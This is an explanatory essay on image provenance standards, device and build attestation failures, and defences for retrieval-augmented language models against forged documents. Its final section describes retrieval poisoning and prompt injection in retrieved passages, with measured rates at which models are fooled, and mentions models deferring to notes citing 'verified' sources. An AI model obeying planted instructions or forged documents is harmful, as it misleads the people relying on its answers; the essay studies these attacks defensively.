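Anyone who can use a trusted key can sign a false statement. In November 2025 Nikon revoked a certificate for its Z6 III camera after a user showed that the camera could sign an AI-made image. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues submitted an image signed under that certificate to two certified validators. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

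The standard's designers made checking for revocation optional out of concern for privacy. A validator that does check must send an online query about the certificate, and the standard forbids the older method of downloading a complete list of revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that a list protects privacy better, because the authority does not learn which certificate a reader is checking.

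C2PA recommends that the signing device obtain the certificate's status and store it in the record. The stored status shows that the certificate had not been revoked when the device signed, which helps with honest records. Like revocation itself, it can't help against a stolen key until someone notices the theft.

Certificates can also cause genuine records to fail validation. One image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The specification describes a photographer's record as remaining valid indefinitely, but according to C2PA's explainer, a record without a timestamp becomes invalid when the signing certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues compare this with US law, which requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

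### Validators that disagree

Golaszewski and colleagues also found images that one widely used tool accepted and another rejected, and tools that disagreed about whether a picture was AI-generated. They attribute this to missing information in the records, permissive rules and weak certification. The C2PA specification is permissive in that a validator needs to support only one version of the standard, and may ignore any part of a record it does not support and process the rest. Version 2.3 lets a record declare which version it follows, but does not require this.

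C2PA presents its certification programme as a risk-based process that holds companies to the standard and allows third-party testing. But Golaszewski and colleagues, who examined version 0.1, found that it certified products without technical review. Young and colleagues are more positive and report that the programme now enforces security levels for signing certificates. The two groups' findings are compatible, because the levels apply to products that create records, while Golaszewski's group objects that validators have no defined security requirements.

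C2PA appears not to have published a reply to the 2026 analysis. In its September 2025 explainer, it answered earlier critics by noting that PDF signatures and secure websites have long used the same kind of certificate, and it distinguished the standard from products that implement it badly. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is well tested. Their objections to timestamps and revocation concern how the standard combines the cryptographic parts, so a perfect implementation would have the same faults. They report that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

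### A record of human editing on an AI-made image

Many AI image generators add a watermark that identifies the picture as AI-made. A validator checks the signed record and a detector looks for the watermark, but neither uses the other's result, so an image can pass both checks with contradictory results. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Integrity Clash".

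Researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and watermarked them with Meta's Pixel Seal tool. They then signed copies with one of two records. One record disclosed that an AI model had created the image, and the other listed only an edit in a photo program. The public validator Content Credentials Verify described the first copy as AI-generated and the second as human-edited. Its only warning for either copy was that the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves, was unrecognised.

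The proposed joint check validates the file's signed record, runs a detector for AI watermarks, and compares the results. It reports a contradiction if the record is valid and does not disclose AI generation, but the detector finds an AI watermark.

| What the file contained | Images tested | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No record, no watermark | 500 | 100% |
| Watermark only | 500 | 100% |
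| Valid record only | 0 | Not tested |
| Watermark and a record disclosing AI | 500 | 100% |
| Watermark and a record of human editing | 2,000 | 100% |

The last row includes 1,500 images that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The watermark has 256 bits, and the detector counts it as present if more than 75% of them match. At least 90.2% matched in the altered images, compared with an average of 50.2% in unmarked images, which is about what guessing would give. If each bit from an unmarked image were a fair coin toss, the chance of passing the threshold would be less than one in a trillion.

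A perfect score is unsurprising with such wide margins, which depend on one unusually robust watermark. If editing destroyed a weaker watermark, the joint check would find only the misleading record and accept it. The researchers also controlled both the signing and the detection. They used no real photographs and did not test the row into which an ordinary signed photograph would fall.

Nemecek and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that the standard permits the omission because it does not require signers to disclose AI generation. Since version 2.1, every standard record has had to include an action for either creating or opening the file, and C2PA's implementation guidance requires a record of newly created content to state what kind of source it came from. The misleading record, as the paper prints it, contains only an "edited" action, so it seems to break the rules, yet the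 public validator displayed it.

The rules still leave a gap, because "opened" shows only that the file already existed. Nothing requires an editing program to look for a watermark before it signs, and Nemecek and colleagues suggest adding that requirement. The procedure that Young and colleagues recommend has the same gap. It stops once it finds a valid record in the file, treating a watermark check as unnecessary.

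### False AI marks on real photographs

The joint check can show that a record and a watermark disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Nemecek and colleagues call the contradictory case an "authenticated fake", which assumes the watermark is right. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can also add a watermark or a record to make a real picture appear synthetic. If someone added an AI watermark to a photograph before a newspaper signed it, the joint check would wrongly label the photograph a fake. It is safer to treat a mismatch as a reason to look for other evidence than as proof of a fake.

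An accurate AI mark can still mislead. In one of Young and colleagues' scenarios, someone makes a trivial change to a real photograph with an AI editing tool, and the tool correctly records that AI modified part of the image. A validator that reads only the watermark may then label the whole picture as generated or modified by AI. This is the reverse of laundering, because the label hides a trustworthy origin.

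Young and colleagues recommend that validators show a small copy of the original and mark the area that changed, so that readers can judge whether the edit matters. This should help when the signed record survives, but they leave testing how readers respond for later work. Nemecek and colleagues' joint check would need similar detail. It looks for one specific statement of AI origin, so it could report a contradiction even when a record accurately disclosed a small AI edit in other terms.

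Programs that judge from the picture alone whether AI made it can cause the same confusion. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's detectors are about 95% accurate on images that come from known generators and haven't been altered to fool them. They cite research in which the precision of off-the-shelf detectors was below 70% on difficult images. They also warn that a very good detector's mistakes may do the most harm, because people trust it most. They consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against a claim that a real picture is fake, but it is unavailable to anyone who took the picture with an ordinary camera.

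### Legal duties to mark AI content

The EU and California now require companies to mark AI-generated content. The table follows the timetable that Young and colleagues set out in January 2026, when California was still amending its law.

| Start | Law | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | EU AI Act | Providers of generative AI | Mark synthetic audio, video, images and text in machine-readable form |
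| August 2026 | California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative AI | Attach a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one, and publish a detection tool |
| January 2027 | California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect, keep and display provenance data |
| January 2027 | California AI Transparency Act | Platforms that host generative AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that lack lasting disclosures |
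| January 2028 | California AI Transparency Act | Makers of new cameras and recorders | Let users add provenance data to what they capture |

The EU's duty applies as far as is technically feasible, and a company that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California requires the hidden disclosure to include the provider's name, the version of the AI system and the date. Its law also requires disclosures to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is feasible.

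Young and colleagues object that no current method achieves this. Novices can remove visible marks, and skilled attackers can remove the best hidden ones. Young and colleagues also worry that California's rule could lead platforms to display forged dates and places beside properly signed records. The rule covers data in any widely adopted format from an established standards body, which may include unsigned metadata that anyone can edit.

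The January 2027 duty requires large platforms to keep these records where feasible, which could reduce how many are lost when files are shared. The duties on providers do less to prevent deliberate deception, because a forger can use an openly available model that adds no marks. Many AI image generators also fell short of the requirements before the duties began. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% had adequate watermarking and 18% used labels like C2PA's. A missing AI mark is therefore still weak evidence that a picture is real.

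### Whether AI systems read the records

The C2PA specification describes assertions as signals that "can be used by a human" to judge trustworthiness. Golaszewski's group tested validators, Nemecek's group tested a program that compares two checks, and Young's group considered what to show readers and investigators. None of the three groups tested whether an AI model weighing an image reads its Content Credential or changes its answer because of it.

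A model that receives only the pixels cannot check the signature. Separate software has to validate the file and pass the result to the model, probably as text. A message saying only that the image is "verified" would be risky, since GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often gave up correct answers when a note attributed a wrong answer to a verified source. The message would need to state which product signed the record, what assertions the record contains and whether a watermark contradicts them. It would also have to come through a channel that the image's supplier cannot write to.

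## What device and software attestation can prove

A camera's signature on a picture proves little if the camera will sign anything. Manufacturers try to prevent this with attestation, a signed statement by a device or build system about what it is or what it ran. Phones, cameras, servers and software build services all produce such statements. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and criminals showed that each can produce a valid signature on something misleading.

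### From a protected key to a trusted root

Google's Pixel 10 phones illustrate the process. Based on the description by the news site Red Hot Cyber, a photograph gets its signature in these steps:

1. A security chip in the phone creates a secret key and stores it.
2. The phone sends Google a signed statement about its hardware and the app that wants to use the key.
3. Google's certificate authority checks the statement and issues a certificate for the key.
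4. The camera app takes a picture, and the chip signs the picture's record with a key that it never uses again.
5. A validator checks the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the authority that issued it. It continues until it reaches a root, a key it already trusts.

A person viewing the picture sees only the result of the last step. Google checked the phone earlier, so the viewer has to trust that Google refused certificates to phones controlled by an intruder. Other manufacturers divide the work differently. Nikon, for example, tells owners that an outside vendor issues the certificates for its cameras.

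Servers and build services use similar chains for other statements. A server can sign a hash of the program it has loaded, and a build service can sign a record of the source code it used to build a software package.

### Four claims behind one signature

People often take a valid attestation as proof of four different things, but the signature alone supports only the first.

| Claim | What else must be true | Where it failed |
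|---|---|---|
| This key signed this statement | Nothing | In none of the cases below |
| The expected program ran, and nothing interfered with it | Nobody had taken over the device or build service | Android phones, TanStack's software packages |
| The program's input was genuine | The data came from the camera's sensor, or from source code that the owners approved | Nikon's Z6 III, Red Hat's software packages |
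| The content is true | The scene or text matches the world | Photographs of screens |

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking a signature also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. Google's messaging app stays within these limits. Sood (2026) reports in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that since September 2026 the app has shown the recorded history of supported photos, videos and audio without determining whether they are real.

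The chance that all four claims hold is a product:

P(all four) = P(key) × P(program | key) × P(input | key, program) × P(truth | key, program, input)

If the four factors are 99.9%, 98%, 95% and 90%, their product is about 84%. Stronger cryptography can improve only the first factor, which is already close to 100%.

### Nikon's invalidated certificates

Nikon added signed records to its Z6 III camera with a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack obtained a valid signature for a picture taken on a camera that had no certificate. He later got his Z6 III to sign an AI-made image of a pug flying an aeroplane. He used a fault in one of the camera's shooting modes, so he did not need to steal the signing key or replace Nikon's software.

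Nikon suspended the service, according to the notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). In a later email to customers, which appears in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon said it had confirmed the problem on 4 September. It announced that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. It told customers that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance", so honest photographers lost their records along with Horshack.

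Neither measure took full effect. The suspension stopped new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. Validation tools did not check for revocation by default. PetaPixel reported that Horshack's images failed validation with the check switched on, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to make it the default. Accounts differ on when the revocation happened, and Golaszewski and colleagues date it to November.

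### Android phones that signed pictures their cameras never took

C2PA, the industry group behind Content Credentials, rates the security of products that create signed records. Google announced in September 2025 that its Pixel Camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest rating then defined. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, wrote that among mobile apps, only those on Android could reach that level.

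In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that this rating did not prevent forgery. He published an AI-generated picture with a valid record describing it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. YouTube also labelled one of his videos as captured with a camera, although it was not.

The phone's attestation failed to reveal the problem because it mainly describes the phone's state at startup. It covers whether the phone loaded the manufacturer's software and which security update it had. Neither changes if an intruder takes control of the phone later. The chip still protects the key from theft, but it signs what the phone's software gives it, and the intruder now controls that software.

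Buchanan wrote that he had told the relevant parties at least 90 days before publishing. The YouTube label disappeared the day his article came out, and he presumed Google had removed it by hand. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have published a reply. His demonstration shows forgery was possible on the highest-rated product, but he did not measure how many forged pictures were in circulation.

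He concludes that signed records on Android are broken in a way that nobody can realistically patch. For software flaws, this depends partly on timing, because Google can fix each one and then refuse certificates to phones without the update. When he wrote, however, working exploits were public for fully updated Pixel phones, and he expects governments and forensic companies to keep private ones. New flaws also keep appearing. *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a hacking contest in October, though the prizes do not show that the winning exploits could forge a camera record.

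Hardware flaws are harder to fix because the chips are already in people's phones, but software can sometimes block attacks on them. Buchanan reports that a hardware attack that had worked on a cheap Samsung phone stopped working after a security update turned on an extra protection. That result is more encouraging than his conclusion, although the same attack still worked on Pixels.

### A photograph of a screen

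Someone can display an AI-made picture on a good monitor and photograph it with a signing camera. The key is safe, the camera runs the right program, and its sensor recorded the light that reached it. Every check passes, but a viewer may wrongly take the photo as evidence that the pictured scene existed. This is laundered provenance, and improving the signature can't prevent it because the signature is already correct.

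Apple's newer design has the same limit. In September 2026 Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image, an optional camera mode that signs data from the iPhone's sensor. Apple objects that systems based on the C2PA standard attach their records after capture, so a failure anywhere in the chain of edits can go undetected. For its own system, Apple guarantees that the result is "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera". A photograph of a screen meets that description, and developers raised this problem soon after the announcement, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Before the launch, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control of both hardware and software might push forgers towards such methods.

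Apple's design dates a picture more precisely than an ordinary trusted timestamp, which gives only the latest time at which the camera could have taken it. The iPhone also keeps a recent signed time from before the exposure, which it renews about every 15 minutes on average, according to Apple passages quoted in Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026). If the earlier time is 14:00 and the later one is 14:20, the camera took the picture between them. But these times don't establish when the event that the picture appears to show took place.

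Identity checks have a related weakness. *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, 2026) describes software that bypasses the camera and presents prepared photos and videos as a live feed. An identity-checking service that trusts the feed because it comes from a genuine app has verified the app but not its input.

### Servers that report which program they run

A user who sends private data to a remote server, or relies on its answers, may want evidence of which program is running there. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. The processor signs a report containing a hash of the program. The user checks that the hash matches the expected one and that the signature traces back through certificates to the processor's manufacturer, such as Intel or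 AMD. Nvidia's confidential computing for AI relies partly on these environments.

In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. The researchers used a device made from cheap, off-the-shelf electronics to observe encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. According to SC Media, they exploited deterministic encryption, in which repeated data can produce repeated patterns. This let them recover secret keys, including ones used for attestation.

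According to CyberInsider, anyone with such a key can produce a valid report without running a protected environment. The report would name the expected program while the operator ran something else or read the user's data. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only with an older type of memory. TEE.fail affected current products from Intel and AMD, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI processors.

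The attack requires both physical access to the server and administrator rights, and both manufacturers consider physical attacks out of scope for their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that company's earlier position unchanged. The researchers recommend software countermeasures, which would probably be expensive. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice.

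The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers in a large cloud provider's guarded buildings and is mainly worried about other customers or remote intruders. It is much less useful when the operator itself is under suspicion. An unknown firm that claims to run a particular AI model on its own machines has the physical access that an attack requires, so its attestation report is weaker evidence than the same report from a well-guarded data centre, and the report does not show which of the two it came from.

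### Malicious packages with accurate records

Programmers assemble most software from packages that other people publish. A build service turns source code into a package, and build provenance is the service's signed record of where the code came from and how it built the package. The main standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). At Level 2, a hosted service produces a signed record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing keys.

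On 11 May 2026, attackers ran their own code inside the genuine release process of TanStack, a collection of tools for web developers, and published 84 malicious releases of 42 TanStack packages. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The TanStack packages carried valid attestations that correctly named TanStack's source repository, its release process and the build service, according to SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the attestation standard.

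npm, the registry that distributed the packages, provides only Level 2 attestations by default, so SLSA corrects several reports that described these as Level 3. It argues that a Level 3 build service would have prevented the attack. SLSA is defending its own standard, but its argument is specific. The attackers relied on one build influencing another and on reaching a signing credential, and Level 3 rules out both.

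Isolation does not protect against malicious code that enters before the build, as a second case shows. On 1 June attackers used a Red Hat employee's compromised account to put malicious code into the company's repositories without review. At least 32 packages, with a combined average of about 80,000 downloads a week, then received valid build provenance. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that the provenance was accurate because Red Hat's own release process had built the packages.

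| | TanStack, May 2026 | Red Hat, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malicious code entered | The release process | The source repositories |
| Did the record name the real source and builder? | Yes | Yes |
| Would isolated builds have stopped it? | Yes, according to SLSA | Probably not |
| Would requiring proof of code review have stopped it? | Probably not | Probably |
| Would rebuilding from the same source have exposed it? | Yes, if builds were repeatable | Probably not, since the source was malicious |

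The answers for the Red Hat case apply SLSA's general description of each check, since nobody has published a test of the checks on that case. A separate signed record of how each change entered the source would provide proof of code review. A software buyer would have to require both records, and an attacker who controlled enough accounts might still meet that requirement.

In the TanStack case, both runs of the release process that published malicious packages ended in failure, a clue that lay outside the attestations and that standard verification tools do not check. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. Grafana Labs, a software company that the attack reached, found that the damage was limited to its GitHub environment and that the attackers had not accessed customers' production systems. It also hired Mandiant,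 a security firm, for an independent audit (*Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, 2026).

### Revoking keys and dating old signatures

The usual response to a stolen key or faulty device is to revoke its certificate. Deciding which earlier signatures to trust is harder. Suppose a thief copies a key on 1 March, and the owner notices on 1 June and has the certificate revoked that day. Signatures from February are sound, but those from March to May could be the owner's or the thief's. A validator that rejects only signatures made after the revocation would accept any forgeries from those three months.

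Validating signatures after a signing key is stolen requires knowing when the theft happened, which the key's owner may be unable to establish. Each signature also needs an independent date, because the thief can write any date into the record. A timestamp authority provides one by signing a hash together with the current time. Timestamps could not have saved Nikon customers' early pictures, because the fault was in the firmware from the start.

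Even a genuine timestamp can mislead. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, October 2026) presented a picture of a lottery ticket showing the winning numbers, with a genuine timestamp from hours before the draw. The timestamp authority had worked correctly. The fault was in the standard's exclusion ranges, which also let researchers change a Pixel photograph's location. The standard cannot abolish exclusion ranges because some file formats need them. Buchanan proposes that it list which parts of each format a signer may exclude and require validators to enforce the list. Golaszewski and colleagues, who had shown that timestamps could be replaced, separately suggest putting signed, timestamped assertions in the record, which would resist such replacement.

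The scope of a revocation also matters. Nikon revoked every certificate it had distributed, while Apple says it can revoke a single photo or all photos from one sensor. Google uses a new key for each picture, which protects photographers' privacy but prevents outsiders from telling which other pictures came from a compromised phone. Only someone with access to non-public records could revoke those pictures together.

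Public logs make it easier to detect when a company secretly changes the program behind its attestations, provided somebody inspects the software. Apple develops its reference images on servers called Private Cloud Compute, and has promised to publish the software for every production server. Researchers can compare that software with hashes in a public log, as 9to5Mac reported when Apple introduced the system. A log does not fix flaws in the hardware, and it would not reveal that a camera had photographed a screen.

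A validator can lower its confidence in records from hardware that nobody can repair. Young and colleagues recommend that tools use the security levels of C2PA certificates to display weaker records in a way that discourages overreliance. This helps only if the levels are kept up to date, since Buchanan's forgeries came from an app with the highest level.

### How much an attested record is still worth

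Attestation makes forgery harder even when it cannot prevent it. Editing a signed picture invalidates its signature, and someone who publishes an impostor package under a similar name cannot produce a Level 2 record that points to the real project's source code. In both cases the forger has to compromise a device or build process, or give it misleading input.

How much the viewer's belief changes depends on how many forgers do so. Suppose 30% of genuine photographs of some kind reach the viewer with a valid camera record, and the viewer starts out thinking a picture is as likely to be real as forged.

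| Fakes that arrive with a valid record | Likelihood ratio | Correct belief that a picture with a record is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 99.7% |
| 1% | 30 | 96.8% |
| 10% | 3 | 75% |

The values in the middle column can fall quickly after a working exploit becomes public, even though the cameras and signatures look the same as before. As with the SEC's announcements, they are also likely to be lowest where a forger has the most to gain, for instance by faking evidence of an attack.

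In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* (2026), Mounir Ibrahim argues that AI systems should make consequential decisions only from authenticated images. Ibrahim is an executive at Truepic, which sells image authentication. He cites a survey by the data company Verisk in which 99% of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, but only 32% felt very confident about detecting deepfakes. He accepts that authentication is not a complete solution but argues that it gives AI a firmer basis for judgement.

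Requiring attestation makes sense when most fraud is casual. An insurer that required attested photographs would stop a claimant who edits a picture of a dented car, and an automated system could easily check the signature. But a determined claimant owns the phone and can choose what to photograph, so the insurer would still need evidence from outside the photograph, such as a repair bill or an inspection of the car.

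## Reaching a correct answer when some sources are forged

An insurer with a photograph, a repair bill and an inspector's report can decide a claim correctly even if one of the three is false. A model that answers from several documents can do the same, but it usually reads them all in one input, where a forged document can affect how it uses the others. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured this effect by corrupting passages retrieved for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model was scored as fooled in 0.4% of answers with no corrupted passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

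### One vote for each document

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question once from each document, without seeing the others, and software combines the answers. A forged document can contain anything, including hostile instructions, but it controls only one answer, however often it repeats a claim.

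For a multiple-choice question, the software can take a majority vote. Suppose honest documents give *c* votes to the correct answer and *w* votes to a wrong one, and there are *m* forged documents. In the worst case all the forged documents support the same wrong answer, which then has *w* + *m* votes. The correct answer is certain to win if

c > w + m

The table applies this to ten documents.

| Correct votes (*c*) | Honest wrong votes (*w*) | Forged votes (*m*) | Documents with no answer | Is the correct answer certain to win? |
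|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes, 7 to 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | No, 5 to 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | No, 4 to 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | No, 1 to 2 |

A forgery counts against the correct answer just as an honest mistake does, much as *f* adds to *b* in the likelihood ratio. RobustRAG leaves out documents from which the model answers "I don't know", so forgeries are dangerous when few honest pages cover a subject, as the last row shows. No honest page discussed Stoner's invented championship, so none could outvote his two pages.

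Votes are harder to count in free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords, counts each at most once per document, and has the model answer again using only the common ones. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one forged document can add at most 1 to any token's total.

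Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three sets and 50 requests for biographies, with ten documents per question or request. They calculated the worst result that a single forged document could cause, whatever it contained. These results are for Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed with one forged document |
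|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The guarantees are lower than the scores under actual attacks. On RealtimeQA, the model scored 64% under both kinds of attack the researchers tried. A better attack might lower that figure, but not below 34% on these questions. A deployed system cannot calculate a guarantee for a user's new question, because the calculation requires the correct answer and documents known to be genuine.

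With five of the ten documents forged, the guaranteed accuracy fell to zero. RobustRAG also took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It is poorly suited to questions that require facts from several documents, because by default the model reads each document separately.

### Keeping the documents that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to keep. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and software finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher. The main model then reads the chosen documents together.

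The table shows scores for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained a prompt injection in the attacked cases.

| Task and method | No attack | Top-ranked document attacked | Lowest-ranked document attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, ordinary RAG | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RealtimeQA, RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies, ordinary RAG | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
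| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The biographies benefit most, because the model writes them from whole documents instead of keywords.

If the contradiction checks were perfect, the method would keep exactly the honest documents whenever less than half of the total were forged. For imperfect checks, Shen and colleagues prove that if at most one fifth of the documents are forged, the chance of keeping any forged document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof holds only for a sufficiently large number of documents, so only the tests support using the method on ten.

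Both results also assume that honest documents nearly always agree, which puts *w* close to zero. With eight honest documents, the proof requires that the checker have less than a one in 16 chance of finding a contradiction between any two of them. This is a strict requirement for subjects on which honest sources disagree.

The preference for higher-ranked documents assumes that they are harder to forge, since search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on ReliabilityRAG, had earlier declined to rely on rankings because attackers can manipulate them. The assumption is reasonable when a forger sets up a new website, but weaker when the forger posts a comment on a page that already ranks well. A version of ReliabilityRAG for larger collections performed reasonably when 20 of 50 documents were forged, but the forged documents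 were the lowest-ranked and the researchers had removed irrelevant pages.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) and *RAGSentinel* (2026) both present methods meant to reach a consensus with a provable guarantee. The method in *PRA-RAG* repeatedly draws three documents from a set of eight and combines numerical representations of the samples.

### When one forger has many identities

A vote protects against forgery only if something keeps *m* small. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied this problem in networks that store copies of a file on several computers in case some are hostile. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many, so all the copies may end up on the same machine. Douceur proved that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

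A network can make each identity prove that it has resources, for instance by solving a puzzle that takes a computer a long time. But a participant with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest one can support 100 identities. If the network does not test all identities at the same moment, a single participant can pass the tests one after another and present any number of identities. A network can also require existing members to vouch for newcomers, but if each newcomer needs five vouchers, five colluding members can admit as many false identities as they like.

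An identity on the web may cost no more than Stoner's $12 domain name, and the Pravda network has about 150 sites. A search engine limits how many such sites reach a model, so a voting system that uses its results relies on the search engine as the central authority. Douceur warns designers to be aware of such implicit reliance, because an apparently unrelated change to the authority can undermine security. Counting only publishers with verified identities would limit *m* more directly but exclude honest anonymous sources.

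### Counting origins instead of pages

Copying can make a majority vote choose the wrong answer even when there is only one forgery. Suppose five newspapers repeat a forged press release, and four other pages independently give the correct answer. The correct answer loses by 4 votes to 5 if the software counts pages, but wins by 4 to 1 if it counts each original source once.

The difficulty is finding the origins. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no rule can do this in general from the reports alone. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and two reports support it, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If one report copies the other, the claim has a probability of 70%. If they are independent, the probability is

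0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%

The reports look identical in both cases, so any single estimate is wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

For each of 300 invented companies, Bara also had a small language model write up to 32 reports from a single memo about the company's revenue. A method that treated the reports as independent calculated ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% with 32. With a method that accounted for the reports' shared origin, the ranges contained it between 85% and 94% of the time. When 16 reports came from 16 different memos, both methods reached 92.7%.

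For *n* equally reliable reports, the equivalent number of independent reports is

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. The result is *n* if ρ is 0, and 1 if ρ is 1. The formula is exact only when the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair is equally correlated. Bara's estimates imply a ρ of about 0.81, which includes both the error in the memo and mistakes that the model tended to repeat at each reading. At that value, 32 reports are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Repeated mistakes may also affect RobustRAG, because the same model reads every document.

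Comparing the wording of reports is a poor way to find their origins. Bara tested a filter that grouped reports by how similar their explanations were. Changing only the wording shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of true origins shifted it by 0.04. Bara designed the wording as a stress test, so the result does not measure how often such filters fail in practice.

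An older approach detects copying by looking for shared mistakes. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that two independent sources seldom give the same false values. Suppose each of two sources is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of nine wrong values at random. They will give the same wrong value 0.11% of the time if independent and 10% if one copies the other, a likelihood ratio of 90 in favour of copying. A shared correct value has a ratio of only 0.90/0.81, or 1.1.

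This approach needs many claims from each source and an estimate of which ones are false. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that it becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes. A forgery that most sources repeat could also pass for a shared truth. The method in *Data Fusion* (2015) assumes that copying between one pair of sources is independent of copying between any other pair. The Pravda sites probably violate this assumption, because they all republish the same kind of state media.

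A language model can also judge whether sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a judge model to group an agent's cited sources by "evidence root", such as an interview, an experiment or a dataset. Reposts and paraphrases of the same material count as one root, and an answer passes only if its sources have at least two roots. An analysis that adds its own verification counts separately, which fits Goldman's account of partial independence. But the judge reads only the documents' text, so Bara's proof applies to it too.

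Records of where each document came from are better evidence than wording, but Bara cautions that publishers have a reason to hide or falsify them if independent evidence carries more weight. Separate origins can also share a cause that nobody recorded. Bara recommends combining reports conservatively when their dependence is unknown. The drawback is that seven honest pages quoting one official announcement then count as a single origin, which two forged pages with no visible connection can outweigh.

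### Evidence that anyone can check

Readers can check some claims directly, without relying on any source. If an anonymous post states that 8,051 is 83 × 97, a reader can multiply the two numbers. Finding the factors of a very large number can take years, but checking them takes moments. Similarly, a program called a proof checker can test whether every step of a formal mathematical proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The reader has to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement means what the author claims, but does not have to trust the author. Readers can also run published code, preferably in an isolated environment, or repeat a measurement with their own instruments.

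In October 2026, recomputation settled a long-standing question about provenance. Many digital signatures rely on elliptic curves whose constants the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Some of the constants come from hashing numbers called seeds, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen seeds that gave it a secret way to break the curves. The best available account was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by hashing a joke about giving "Bob and Jerry" a raise, but nobody remembered the exact wording.

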